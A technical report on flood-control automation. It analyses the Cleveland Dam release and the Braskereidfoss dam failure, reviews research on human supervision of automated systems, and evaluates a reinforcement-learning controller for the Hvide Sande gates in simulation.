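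At about 13:40 on 1 October 2020, during maintenance, the gate unexpectedly began to lower. The flow in the river rose from 50 to 325 cubic metres per second, and the level at a gauge just below the dam rose from 1.8 to 4 metres. A witness estimated that the water rose three metres within three minutes. People were fishing in the river, parts of which run between almost vertical rock walls. Two men escaped by climbing about 15 metres of cliff, pulling themselves from tree to tree. The river swept away at least five people, and a father and his adult son died.

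A week later, Metro Vancouver said that the "clearest contributing factor" was human error in programming the gate's control system. An internal investigation reached the same conclusion, and Metro Vancouver dismissed three employees. The case study does not explain which instruction was wrong, what the alarms showed, or when control room staff realised that the gate was opening, so it is unclear whether they could have stopped it sooner. Even a quick response might have come too late for the people nearest the dam, but it could have shortened the surge.

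The gate had also opened unexpectedly in 2001, trapping four fishermen. Metro Vancouver then replaced the mechanical controls with an electronic automatic system, but another unexpected release followed in June 2002. CTV News reported that Jerry Dobrovolny, Metro Vancouver's chief administrative officer, told a committee in 2020 that the computerised system behind the new accident had caused several uncontrolled releases in the early 2000s. If the case study is right that this system was installed after the 2001 release, it can hardly have caused that one.

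After 2002, Metro Vancouver added a river gauge, backup measurements, cameras, and alarms for the reservoir level and gate position. It also put up more warning signs and introduced a lockout procedure to protect its own workers in the river channel. It considered a public warning system but rejected it because of technical difficulties. According to North Shore News, there was still no siren or horn in 2020. An alarm in the control room could therefore help people on the river only if staff stopped the gate in time.

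According to documents obtained by CTV News, a 2016 review found that several pieces of other safety work recommended in 2009 had still not been done. The most urgent was to write a dam safety management system. Such a document might have included rules for testing changes to the control software, but nothing published shows that it would have caught this error.

Dobrovolny expected the gate to stay locked through the following winter. In spring 2021, Metro Vancouver installed temporary public alarms, signs, fences and an emergency override for the gate. It planned to install a permanent warning system in 2025 and 2026. The case study also cites a 2022 news report that a couple was suing Metro Vancouver over the accident, but gives no outcome.

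### Braskereidfoss: floodgates that nobody opened

The three large floodgates at Norway's Braskereidfoss dam had no automatic opening, and the consultancy DNV found no technical fault that had kept them shut. DNV's report appears in Hafslund Eco's *Investigation of adverse event at Braskereidfoss Dam, Våler Municipality* (2023). On the day the dam failed, the chair of Hafslund Eco, which owns it, had mistakenly said that its hatches should have opened automatically (Euronews, 2023).

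Braskereidfoss is a small hydroelectric dam on the Glomma river. Operators in Lillehammer controlled its floodgates remotely, along with gates at many other sites. The floodgates were on manual control because frequent automatic adjustments could have worn out the equipment. Only a smaller gate near the riverbed adjusted automatically to the measured water level.

Storm Hans brought extreme rain to the region. At midnight on 9 August, 1,617 cubic metres of water per second were flowing down the river. The operators had last set the three floodgates to pass about 800 between them, and the rest of the dam was close to its limit:

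800 + 270 (bottom gate) + 90 (timber gate) + 450 (turbines) = 1,610 m³/s

The dam was therefore passing almost exactly as much water as arrived. By 06:00 the flow had risen to 1,905 cubic metres per second, and only the floodgates, which were about one-fifth open, could pass the extra 300. Each gate can pass 750 at the normal maximum water level, so fully opening one during the night would probably have been enough until 06:00.

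| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 August, 22:55 | The operators send their last floodgate command of the evening |
| About 23:30 | Two visiting staff fully open the timber gate, which has no remote control |
| 9 August, 00:13 | The operations centre blocks flow alerts from the bottom gate until 07:00 |
| About 00:40 | The visiting staff leave, and the bottom gate reaches its maximum opening |
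| About 02:00 | The water passes 163.20 m, the normal maximum |
| 02:01 to 02:18 | Several alarms warn of high water, but nobody responds |
| About 05:20 | The water overflows the gauge's measuring tank, and the reading stops rising |
| About 05:30 | The water passes 165 m and starts to flood the gatehouses and power station |
| 06:17 | A pump alarm alerts the operators, and a generator stops |
| About 06:45 | Staff arrive and find the gatehouses under water |
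| 06:51 | The operators try to open the floodgates remotely |
| 07:18 to 07:36 | Staff open one floodgate by about 40 cm from a control room at the dam |
| About 16:30 | The earth embankment beside the power station gives way |

Nobody was hurt, but the flood wrecked the power station and destroyed the road across the dam.

#### What the operators could see

The operators had enough information to recognise the danger, but it reached them among many other alarms. Between 10 and 15 sites were sending alarms every hour that night. In the half hour after 02:00, when the water passed its normal maximum, staff at the centre spent about 17 minutes on seven telephone calls. One operator was working a second consecutive 16-hour night shift. The operators kept some dams permanently on screen, but not Braskereidfoss.

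The alarms were also poor. Until 2017, one read "water level high". The company then changed it to "water level abnormal", which could mean high, low or just waves, and the investigators found no reason for the change. That night the alarm switched on and off several times before staying on from 02:04. The visiting staff had warned the operators that opening the timber gate might make the water level fluctuate, so the first few alarms had an innocent explanation.

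An alarm for critically high water was set at 165 metres, the height at which water starts to pour into the gatehouses. The operators thought it would sound shortly after 163.25 metres. It might not have sounded even at 165 metres, because the gauge's tank overflowed and its reading levelled off at about 164.76 metres. The log first shows the alarm at 07:02, but the investigators thought the station's signals were unreliable by then.

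The bottom gate was the only one that adjusted itself, and its alerts showed that it was reaching its limit, after which any further rise in the river would raise the water behind the dam. Blocking the alerts made sense at the time, because almost 20 had just arrived. An alarm system could let operators silence such repeated alerts but still sound once when the gate can open no further.

#### A good forecast and an empty dam

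The forecast was fairly good. On the afternoon of 8 August, the emergency team expected the flow could peak at 2,000 cubic metres per second. The company's plan required staff at the dam once the flow reached 1,800, unless the team agreed otherwise. If the river rose steadily between midnight and 06:00, the flow passed 1,800 at about 03:50.

The team instead sent two people to travel between three dams, because it had few staff and assumed the operators in Lillehammer would call them back if necessary. When the two left Braskereidfoss, they and the operator they spoke to believed the dam was under control. Another operator may have thought someone was staying there. DNV concluded that keeping staff at the dam throughout the storm could have prevented the accident.

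The company had not assessed the risk that the operations centre might miss an alarm and leave the gates shut. Until about 2005, alarms from the dam had also gone directly to a duty officer at home, who could have noticed one that the centre missed. The company ended this arrangement when it began staffing the centre around the clock.

Hafslund Eco now requires staff to be at the dam at lower flows than before and can add operators in an emergency. It also planned clearer alarms, better protection against flooding, and an emergency regulator that opens the gates without an operator. In an inspection after the accident, the Norwegian regulator NVE described the company's investigation as thorough. Hafslund Kraft's *Reetablering av dam og kraftverk etter dambrudd i 2023* (2024) sets out plans to rebuild the dam and power station.

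### What failed at each site

The word "malfunction" covers very different problems at the three sites.

| Type of failure | IJmuiden | Cleveland Dam | Braskereidfoss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding | Operators blamed the storm for the high water | Not reported | Nobody ordered the floodgates to open further |
| Sensing and alarms | The alarm did not sound | No public alarm existed | The alarms were unclear, and the gauge overflowed |
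| Programming | Software changes are a suspected cause | A programming error opened the gate | The controls worked as designed, without automatic opening |
| Power | Gravity can close the gates | Not reported | Floodwater disabled the motors and emergency generator |
| Access | A technician had to reach the site | Steep rock walls hindered escape | Staff found flooded gatehouses and lacked a key |

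The distinction affects which remedy would work. Better software testing might have prevented the Cleveland Dam accident. It would not have helped at Braskereidfoss, where the software worked as designed, but an additional operator in Lillehammer might have noticed the water rising there. An additional operator at Cleveland Dam could not have warned people on the Capilano River, because there was no siren.

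Metro Vancouver and DNV also treated human error differently. Metro Vancouver dismissed three employees. DNV rejected the term "human error" and attributed the missed alarms to weaknesses in the system, although the operators said they could have prevented the accident by responding to the alarms. DNV's approach is more useful for prevention. Even if all three dismissed employees had been careless, their replacements could also make a programming mistake, and the gate would need a separate check to stop that mistake.

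### Reaching the gates in time

An override is of little use if nobody can reach the controls or the gate has no power. Zeelenberg writes that the gates at IJmuiden can close under their own weight, so a technician can lower them even if the motors have no electricity. But it took 99 minutes to shut the gates after the operators noticed the high water. At 7 centimetres an hour, the canal rose about 12 centimetres in that time.

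At Braskereidfoss, every way of opening the gates depended on equipment that the flood could reach. The gates' electric motors and hand cranks were all in the gatehouses. One gatehouse was likely to flood at 164.4 metres, through a pipe for measuring the water level, and the others at 165 metres. If the water rose steadily, it reached 164.4 metres at about 04:30, nearly two hours before the operators noticed the problem.

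Water also stopped the generators, which cut off the flow through the turbines, so the river behind the dam rose even faster. The emergency generator stood four metres below the top of the dam. It started at 06:40, but its power supply failed at 09:05 after water entered the building.

The staff who arrived at 06:45 could not safely enter the gatehouses. The dam had another control room, but they had no key and had to wait half an hour for employees of the local grid company to let them in. A cable fire then filled the room with smoke, and they had to leave to put on breathing equipment. They opened one gate slightly before it stopped responding.

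Engineers had described much of this in 1992, in a study for the Norwegian authorities that used Braskereidfoss as an example. They warned that water above 165 metres would probably flood the motors and make the floodgates impossible to raise. They recommended that the owner consider a separate emergency lifting mechanism, improve the drainage in the gatehouses, and seal a gap through which water could enter the power station. The owner had done none of this by 2023. DNV added that staff had never tested some of the backup methods, such as raising the gates with hand cranks or a mobile crane.

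These details should determine when an alarm sounds. If staff need half an hour to reach a dam and another half hour to get into the control room and start moving a gate, the alarm has to sound at least an hour before the water reaches the motors. At Braskereidfoss, the water rose about 50 centimetres an hour between 02:00 and 05:30. To protect the lowest gatehouse, the critical alarm would have had to sound below about 163.9 metres, more than a metre lower than its actual setting.

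### Which position is safe?

Engineers often design a machine to move to a safe position when its controls fail. The gates at IJmuiden and Braskereidfoss instead stayed where the last command had left them. Staying in place can be a sensible short-term response to a fault, but at IJmuiden the tide was about to turn, and at Braskereidfoss the river was still rising.

The safe position for a sea sluice is closed, at least for a few hours. An independent system at IJmuiden could compare the levels of the sea and the canal and drop the gates whenever the sea was higher. Like the emergency system at the Eastern Scheldt barrier, it would need neither a forecast nor an operator. The gates could not stay closed indefinitely, because the pumps can remove only about half as much water as the gates can, and rain would eventually raise the canal.

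When a river is in flood, the safe position for a dam's floodgates is open. The emergency regulator that DNV recommended would open the floodgates if the water rose above the normal maximum and nobody acted. On 9 August it would have opened them at about 02:00, some three and a half hours before the water overtopped the dam.

However, opening all the floodgates at once because of a faulty gauge could be dangerous. At the normal maximum water level, they can release 2,250 cubic metres per second, more than four times the river's usual August flow. Lowering the water quickly could also cause a landslide near a railway. The regulator would therefore have to open the gates in stages and preferably require two of the dam's three water-level measurements to agree.

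Neither an open nor a closed gate is safe in all conditions. Cleveland Dam has to release water in a storm, but a sudden release in mild weather can kill people in the river below. When the gate began to open on 1 October, stopping it would have been safe for some time. If the reservoir's inflow was 50 cubic metres per second, equal to the flow in the river below, holding all of it back for a day would have used about 6% of the reservoir's capacity.

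A shield, a separate check that blocks dangerous commands, could also limit how fast the gate opens. If the flow could rise by only 50 cubic metres per second each hour, the increase that took minutes in 2020 would have taken five and a half hours. Most people would have had time to notice the rising water and leave, and operators could have found the programming error. In a severe storm, the same limit could prevent the dam from releasing enough water, so the limit would have to rise as the reservoir filled, and sirens would have to sound before the gate moved faster.

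## Experiments on operators who supervise automation

Staff at IJmuiden and Braskereidfoss had readings showing high water well before they realised that the gates were in the wrong position. Psychologists had described this kind of problem decades earlier in factories, power stations and aircraft. Their experiments help to explain why people who supervise a computer can be slow to correct it. None of the experiments described here tested staff at a dam or barrier, so applying the results to flood control is an inference.

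### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating a process can make the operator's job harder. She was a psychologist at University College London and wrote mainly about industrial plants. Her argument has five steps:

1. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave operators the rest, including faults nobody foresaw.
2. Operators who no longer run the process lose practice. When they take over, they may overcorrect, and they cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own mistake.
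3. They also lose knowledge, because people best remember what they use often.
4. Something has usually gone wrong by the time they take over, so they need more skill than usual.
5. Until then, they have to judge a computer that the company installed because it decides better than they do.

The fifth step contains two difficulties. According to the research Bainbridge cites, even highly motivated people can watch a display on which little happens for only about half an hour before they stop noticing changes reliably. Operators therefore need an automatic alarm to detect changes, and someone then has to notice if the alarm fails. The second difficulty is judging the computer's decisions. If a computer uses more information than a person can, and does so faster, the person can check only whether its decision looks acceptable.

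This second difficulty is smaller at the Maeslant barrier than in many factories. BOS closes the barrier when its forecast passes a fixed level, so a team member can check that step at a glance and compare the forecast with the one from Lelystad. A water board's operator has no such simple check on an optimised pumping plan. For such cases, Bainbridge advises making the computer decide by a method, and at a speed, that the operator can follow, even if another method would be more efficient. The ranked settings that van Nooijen and colleagues propose for polder pumps are an example of such a method.

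Loss of manual skill is less of a problem at a barrier than in the processes Bainbridge had in mind, which operators steer continuously and where fine timing matters. A barrier team mostly starts and stops steps in a sequence. It is more likely to lack the knowledge it needs to diagnose a fault. Bainbridge warned that early automated plants were relying on former manual operators, whose skills the next generation could not be expected to have. The Maeslant barrier faces the same problem because the specialists who learned the job during its construction are leaving.

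### Measuring the cost of more automation

Bainbridge based her argument on earlier studies and examples and did not test it herself. Endsley and Kiris tested part of it in 1995 with a navigation task. An expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts, helped the participants and then failed. Participants who were less aware of the situation took longer to decide after the failure. Their awareness depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely reason for low awareness was that people had begun to receive decisions passively instead of working them out.

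A later experiment, reported in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), had a different result. Thirty people did a control task with the work divided between person and computer in several ways. As automation increased, their awareness tended to rise and their performance after a failure hardly changed.

In a 2014 meta-analysis, a group of psychologists combined 18 experiments to look for a general pattern. They summarise it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues). Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation on the same task. The researchers ranked the conditions by how much the computer did and calculated the correlation between that ranking and the results. A correlation of 1 means that an outcome always rose with more automation, and −1 means that it always fell.

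| Outcome | Number of experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

Operators with more automation performed better in routine work but worse when the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

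The correlations show the direction of the effect but not its size. A value of −0.34 could mean that people needed two extra seconds or two extra minutes, and at a flood barrier only the longer delay might matter. Only five of the nine experiments that measured performance after a failure found that it got worse with more automation. Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments.

The researchers found a much stronger pattern in six experiments comparing software that only analyses information with software that also helps to choose an action. In these experiments, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90. However, the individual results indicate that only two of the six measured performance after a failure, and members of the same research group ran both. The finding is a reason for caution but is too narrow to establish a general rule.

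If this finding holds for flood control, having a person approve each command may give less protection than it seems to. An advisory system that recommends a release, as the dispatchers' system in Ningbo does, has already helped to choose the action before a person makes the final decision. At the Thames Barrier, the Duty Controller must work out what to do from the forecasters' figures and, on this evidence, should be better prepared than the Ningbo dispatchers for a day when the software is wrong.

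### Professional crews in a nuclear simulator

Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that experiments with simple tasks could predict what happens in a complex plant. They thought the two differ in kind, because the parts of a complex plant can interact in ways nobody can predict. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they then reported an experiment with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale control room simulator.

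Eight crews worked through procedures on a computer, once by hand and three times with increasing automation. Each scenario, as Skraaning and Jamieson later described it, began with a test of about 30 minutes, in which 16 small valves opened and closed to operate the plant's pressure relief system. One relief valve stuck open, and the crew was supposed to shut a second valve behind it. The plant then suffered another fault, such as a leak, and finally the reactor shut down automatically. After each of these events, the crew had to close the second valve quickly to keep the reactor from losing coolant through the stuck one.

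The amount of automation had no measurable effect on how fast or how well the crews responded. Their situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of what the meta-analysis predicts. To measure awareness, the researchers asked the operators after each scenario how important various readings had been, and compared their answers with experts' answers.

Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues objected that this was not a proper test. The table lists four of their objections with Skraaning and Jamieson's replies.

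| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| A valve failed, while the automated procedure system kept working | The stuck valve also stopped the automation from continuing, and operators experience any loss of its help as a failure |
| The questions showed whether operators knew which readings mattered, not whether they knew the current values | Nobody has sufficiently validated any awareness measure for this kind of work, and the crews had to keep track of the valve throughout |
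| The crews themselves felt more out of the loop with more automation | Unfamiliar software or a dislike of automation could explain this |
| Eight crews may be too few to reveal a difference | Adding two more scenarios gave a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the assumed size, and there was still none |

Wickens and colleagues also pointed out that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could test only half of the trade-off.

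The reply about sample size is convincing. With the extra data, the differences in response time and performance could easily have arisen by chance. The awareness result is much weaker. A member of the Maeslant team could know that the flow at Lobith matters without knowing that it has just passed 6,000 cubic metres per second, and would then misjudge when the barrier will close. In another nuclear experiment, with automated emergency procedures, more automation improved performance and reduced workload but lowered awareness.

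The objection about the valve matters most for flood control, because a barrier team could face two kinds of failure. If a pump breaks while BESW continues to work, the team is in much the same position as the nuclear crews, whose results are reassuring. If BOS calculates a wrong water level and therefore plans no closure, the automation itself is wrong and nothing visibly stops. The nuclear experiment provides little evidence about that second case.

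Metzger and Parasuraman tested 20 experienced air traffic controllers with software that predicts when aircraft will come too close to each other. The controllers did better with the software than without it while it worked. When it was unreliable, they tended to do worse than without it, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

Both sides of the dispute want more experiments with professionals, and Skraaning and Jamieson add that researchers should test more realistic failures. They cite a review of research on automated driving in which Kanaan and Donmez found only two studies of "systemic failures". In such a failure, the automation may follow its program correctly but act on a faulty sensor or meet a situation its designers did not plan for. At a barrier, the cause could be a stuck water-level gauge or the flaw that lets BESW switch on more pumps than the power supply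 allows.

### Relying on what the computer highlights

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it enough, or to overlook a problem because the computer has not flagged it. Researchers attribute it partly to too much trust in the automation and partly to limited attention.

*The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) measured the second kind of mistake in simulated air traffic control. Software highlighted aircraft that might come into conflict, and a more advanced aid gave further help. When the highlighting worked, it could help participants notice that the advanced aid had failed. When the highlighting failed, the share of participants who missed a failure was 42 percentage points higher in one condition and 15 points higher in another than when the advanced aid failed. Participants had apparently stopped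 looking closely at aircraft that the software did not highlight.

A control room for dams or pumps could have the same weakness. Software that marks suspicious gauges in red helps an operator who is responsible for dozens of sites, but a faulty gauge that the software fails to mark may get less attention than it would have without the software. The operator needs a routine check that does not depend on the marking, such as comparing the level at each high-risk dam with the level upstream every hour during a flood.

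However, extra checks can make performance worse. Bainbridge describes an experiment by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with a computer's help, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. A dispatcher who calculates each release independently and then studies the software's recommendation may do two jobs in the time available for one. Dispatchers would do better to save the independent calculation for the few decisions that would be hard to reverse.

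Better situation awareness also does not guarantee better decisions. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate link between it and task performance. An operator may understand what a gate is doing but lack the authority, the key or the electricity to move it.

### Hours to respond, years between storms

Bainbridge argued that the right response to a failure depends heavily on how much time people have. An automatic system has to respond to danger that develops within seconds, but people who have several minutes can often work out what is happening and act. Most storm surges leave much more time. In December 2023, the Maeslant team was in place 17 hours before the gates moved, long enough to call a software specialist or ask the forecasters to repeat a calculation.

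The early start also solves a problem that Bainbridge saw in sudden takeovers. People who control a process keep a running picture of it in their heads, including what they expect to happen next. An operator who takes over suddenly has to act without this picture. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to build it. A barrier team can build it during the afternoon, provided that its members follow the forecast and predict the next step themselves instead of waiting for an alarm.

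A 17-hour operation lasts far longer than the half hour for which people can watch a quiet screen effectively. Rotating operators helps only partly, because each new one may need up to half an hour to catch up. Continuous monitoring should therefore be left to alarms, while people meet at fixed times to compare forecasts and agree on what would make them intervene. Keeping a log is not enough, since Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Requiring operators to log the water level they expect in an hour would at least make them think about it.

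Extra time to respond does not help until someone notices the problem, as the flood at Braskereidfoss showed. At Cleveland Dam, the water rose within minutes, so the laboratory experiments on sudden failures match that case more closely.

The clearest difference between flood control and the experiments is that automation fails far less often in flood control. Loft, a psychologist whom Skraaning and Jamieson quote, says researchers typically give participants a fixed number of failures at random moments. The participants soon learn to expect them. In the nuclear experiment, a relief valve stuck in every scenario, although Skraaning and Jamieson report that the crews still varied widely in whether and when they found the solution. A member of a barrier team may work for ten years and see one storm closure, which will probably go well. People at a barrier may therefore be worse at noticing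 a first failure than experiments with repeated failures suggest.

### Drills and manual operation

Bainbridge's simplest remedy for lost skill is to let operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift. She knew of one automated plant where operators switched to manual control at night unless a manager was present, so some operators evidently wanted to work by hand. A barrier cannot close every day, but an occasional manual closure in calm weather, like the one at the Maeslant barrier in 2016, gives staff practice with the controls and tests the manual equipment.

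Staff need a simulator to practise recognising a wrong decision by the computer, but it can be fairly simple. According to Bainbridge, a very basic one can teach how a process normally behaves, and only fast, precise reactions require an accurate replica. Pictures of a control panel are enough to teach faults that operators can recognise from a single steady view, but a fault that develops over time needs a simulator that changes over time. A barrier team could practise the hardest part of deciding whether to overrule BOS on a few screens that replay a storm with a forecast that slowly goes wrong, without needing to feel the gates move.

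No simulator can include a fault that its makers have not imagined. Bainbridge therefore recommends training people in general methods for solving problems, using faults that the trainer knows about but the trainees do not. She finds it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence the instructions lack. Skraaning and Jamieson similarly suspect that training at nuclear plants, which consists mostly of following procedures, may not prepare crews for systemic failures, but they do not present a test of this.

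Drills could also provide evidence that Rijkswaterstaat needs for its reliability calculation. On one reading of Waasdorp's figures, staff have to recover at least six of every seven failures of the automatic system for the Maeslant barrier to meet the legal limit. If they really succeeded only six times in seven, the chance of 20 successes in a row would be:

(6/7)²⁰ ≈ 0.046

Twenty consecutive successful drills would therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the team is at least that good under the conditions of the drills. If the team failed one drill, it would need 32 in total. At one drill a month, 20 drills would take less than two years and 32 would take less than three. The simulated faults would have to resemble real ones in type and difficulty, and some drills should take place at night with tired staff. Even then, the result might not hold in a severe storm, but it would be better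 evidence than error probabilities from a 1983 handbook.

Managers should stage faults only in the simulator. Bainbridge warns that making a working computer fail more often to keep people alert would teach them not to trust it. A team that had seen several staged faults in BOS itself might override a correct decision in a real storm.

Training operators for an event that may not happen for years costs money. Bainbridge considered it perhaps the final irony that the automatic systems that work best may need the most spending on training.

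### Showing the controller's plan and reasons

Evidence is mixed on whether operators supervise a computer better when they can see what it is about to do and why. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, reported experiments on displays that make automation more visible. The displays helped when the automation controlled individual components, but a third experiment, in which the automation carried out whole procedures, did not reproduce the benefit.

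In flood control, a screen showing that BESW has opened a valve in the dock is an example of the first type. Screens that explain the entire closing sequence or a five-day pumping plan are closer to the second. Pothof and Miltenburg's advice to show which aims and limits determine a plan is still sensible, but a water board should test it with its own operators before relying on it. A simple test would be to show the reasons to only half of the operators and ask all of them to find the same wrong pump capacity in the software.

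One thing a display should certainly reveal is how much the automation is compensating for a fault. Bainbridge points out that a controller can hide a failure by correcting for its effects until it can no longer do so. Suppose that three pumps can each remove 10 cubic metres per second from a canal and the inflow is 18. If one pump fails, the controller runs the other two harder and the water level does not change. An operator who watches only the level sees nothing unusual, although the spare capacity has fallen:

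30 − 18 = 12 m³/s

20 − 18 = 2 m³/s

If the inflow then rises to 25 cubic metres per second, the canal gains 5 cubic metres of water every second. Its surface covers 2 square kilometres, so the water level rises by 0.9 centimetres an hour, and the operator learns of the fault only after the time for repairing it has passed. A display of the spare capacity would have shown the fault at once.

The main water levels should also reach the operators by a route that bypasses the controller. Bainbridge calls it sensible to use directly wired displays for the most important readings and software for the details. Otherwise, people used to computer displays may have nothing to work with when the computer fails. This is a concern at the Maeslant barrier, where staff follow a closure on screens that are part of BESW.

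### Warning that a forecast is uncertain

Operators can prepare for a wrong decision by the automation if they know when one is likely. Loft has observed that people in aviation and defence learn the conditions in which their automation is unreliable, and can predict when they will have to step in. Participants in an experiment cannot learn this if the failures are random. His observation supports warning a flood team when forecast confidence is low, but it does not show how much the warning would help.

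The warning also has to change what people do, which the one before the Venice flood of December 2020 failed to do. At a barrier with an operational team, the team could come in earlier after a low-confidence warning.

BOS called the Maeslant team at a forecast of 2.60 metres in 2007, which is 40 centimetres below the closing level at Rotterdam. If forecast errors are symmetrical and have a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, the chance that the water will still pass 3.00 metres is:

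Φ((2.60 − 3.00) / 0.20) ≈ 0.023

If the weather models disagree and the standard deviation is 40 centimetres, the chance rises to about 16%. To keep it at 2.3%, BOS would have to call the team at 2.20 metres. The team would then turn out unnecessarily more often, and Rijkswaterstaat would have to decide how many unnecessary call-outs it could make before staff took them less seriously. To reduce the burden, it could first call in one or two people to compare the forecasts, then the rest of the team if doubt remained.

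## Learned gate controllers: Ringkøbing Fjord and later simulations

A learned controller gets its rules from machine learning, usually in simulation, instead of from an engineer's written procedure. Unlike the Maeslant team, the people who supervise it therefore have no fixed rule to compare its actions with. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Gate Control* (2026), Kristjansen, Larsen and colleagues developed one for the 14 gates at Hvide Sande on the west coast of Denmark. People operate these gates today, and the controller has run only in simulation.

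### Fourteen gates between a fjord and the sea

The gates separate the North Sea from Ringkøbing Fjord, which covers 290 square kilometres and is at most 5 metres deep. Operators let water out when streams have filled the fjord, let seawater in after dry periods, and keep the sea out during storms. They follow the Danish Coastal Authority's operating principles but can choose when to open gates and how many to open. Rising seas are shortening the periods in which the fjord can drain.

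From the authority's informal description, the researchers derived three safety requirements:

- The fjord must stay between 0.00 and 0.25 metres above the Danish reference height. Higher water floods homes, and lower water dries out nesting sites.
- Seawater may enter only when the wind is above 8 metres per second, so that it mixes properly. In weaker wind, one gate may still open for fish.
- The gates must be closed when the two water levels differ by more than 1 metre, because the force could damage them.

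The operators also have to let fish through, limit wear on the gates, and close them when a boat approaches the nearby lock, where the current could be dangerous. These aims conflict, since closing the gates for a boat also stops the fish.

### The simulated fjord

The controller learns in a computer model, because practising on the real gates would mean flooding real houses. The model calculates the flow through the gates with a formula that the authority uses for rough estimates:

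Q = K × A × √|Δh|

Here Q is the flow in cubic metres per second, A is the underwater area of the opening, and Δh is the difference in water level between the sea and the fjord. K is 3.8 when water flows in and −3.5 when it flows out. Because of the square root, quadrupling the difference in level only doubles the flow.

The model then adds the water from the streams and divides the total by the surface area of the fjord:

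change in level per second = (Q + Q_streams) / 290,000,000

It uses a monthly average for the flow from the streams. In January this is 86 cubic metres per second, which raises the fjord by 2.6 centimetres a day when the gates are closed. In August the rise is 1.1 centimetres a day. These averages leave out extreme rain and melting snow, which are among the conditions where operators would most need help.

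### A new controller every six hours

The software uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions many times and gradually favours those that lead to the lowest penalty. It simulates the next three days 6,000 times, using the forecast of sea level and wind, and produces a decision tree that gives an action for every combination of water levels, wind and waiting boats. Unlike model-predictive control, which produces one series of settings, the tree also covers situations that may never arise, such as a boat arriving at an inconvenient time.

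Every ten minutes, the controller chooses between closing all the gates, opening one, and opening all 14. Operators mostly use these three settings already. The controller makes 432 decisions over three days.

In the proposed arrangement, a new forecast arrives every six hours, and the previous controller keeps operating the gates while the software trains a new one. Training one controller takes about an hour. The researchers train three and keep the best, which would take about three hours if the computer trained them one after another.

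Relearning lets the controller adapt to rising seas, but it makes supervision harder. The operators would get a new controller every six hours, so they could not learn how any one of them behaves, and a test or proof of one would not apply to the next.

### Weights as a political choice

The computer enforces two of the safety requirements directly. In the model, the controller cannot open all the gates to the sea in weak wind, or open any when the levels differ by more than a metre. The requirement to keep the fjord between 0.00 and 0.25 metres is only a penalty in the cost function:

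J = 1,000,000 × t_out + 0.1 × W + 20 × n + 1 × t_fish

Here t_out is the number of minutes outside the safe range, W is the sum of boats' squared waiting times, n is the number of changes to the gate setting, and t_fish is the number of minutes when fish could pass but all the gates are closed. One minute outside the range carries the same penalty as 50,000 gate changes.

The other weights determine how the controller resolves smaller conflicts. Suppose the gates are closed, no boat is waiting, and the sea comes close enough to the fjord's level for fish to pass. Opening a gate and closing it again loses 2 × 20 = 40 points, so it is worthwhile only if fish can pass for more than 40 minutes. Doubling the weight on fish lowers that threshold to 20 minutes, but the gates then wear out faster and the authority pays for the repairs.

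Kristjansen and colleagues call the choice of weights "a political matter", because it depends on what the owner of the gates considers a good balance. At present an operator strikes that balance case by case. With a learned controller, residents, fishermen and boat owners would have to argue for their interests before the software starts learning.

Someone also has to choose how heavily to weight safety. The researchers tried six weights from 10 to 1,000,000 and learned 50 controllers for each weight in each of three sea conditions, 900 in all. The worst controller left the safe range about 0.55% of the time, or 24 minutes in three days, and only by millimetres. Higher weights tended to make boats wait longer and leave the gates closed to fish more often. A weight of 1,000 prevented almost all the breaches, so the weight of 1,000,000 used in the main experiment may have sacrificed some of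 the other aims for very little extra safety.

### Results for three periods in 2018

The researchers compared the learned controllers with a scripted baseline in three periods of three days, using recorded sea levels and wind.

| Sea | Controller | Time in the safe range | Lowest and highest fjord level | Gate changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Baseline | 63.2% | −0.1 to 7.3 cm | 26.2 |
| Normal | Learned | 100% | 4.0 to 7.6 cm | 40.3 |
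| Low | Baseline | 82.0% | −0.2 to 14.7 cm | 36.1 |
| Low | Learned | 100% | 3.5 to 14.7 cm | 37.4 |
| High | Baseline | 76.9% | 5.5 to 27.0 cm | 26.4 |
| High | Learned | 100% | 6.0 to 17.2 cm | 32.4 |

Boats waited an average of about nine minutes or less under either controller. Fish could pass at least 95% of the time that conditions allowed, and the learned controller raised this share from 95.7% to 99.1% in the normal period.

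The drawback was up to 54% more gate changes. The increase in wear could differ, because moving one gate and moving all 14 each count as one change. Even at 40 changes in three days, or one every 1.8 hours on average, a person could check each one.

### How much better than the operators?

The experiment compared the learned controllers with a baseline that the researchers and the authority wrote from internal guidelines, because operators differ in how they work. The baseline reacts to the current water levels, wind and boats, and ignores the forecast. The experiment therefore does not show that the learned controllers are better than the people at Hvide Sande. Records of the fjord's actual level in 2018 could show how well the operators did, but the researchers used them only to set the simulation's starting level.

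Most of the baseline's breaches were also tiny. In the normal period, the water level was outside the safe range for about 26 hours, but never by more than a millimetre. These breaches came from a crude rule that opens all the gates to the sea whenever the fjord is above 0.00 metres, which drains the water right down to the limit. Stopping a centimetre higher would probably have prevented nearly all the breaches in the normal and low periods, without any machine learning.

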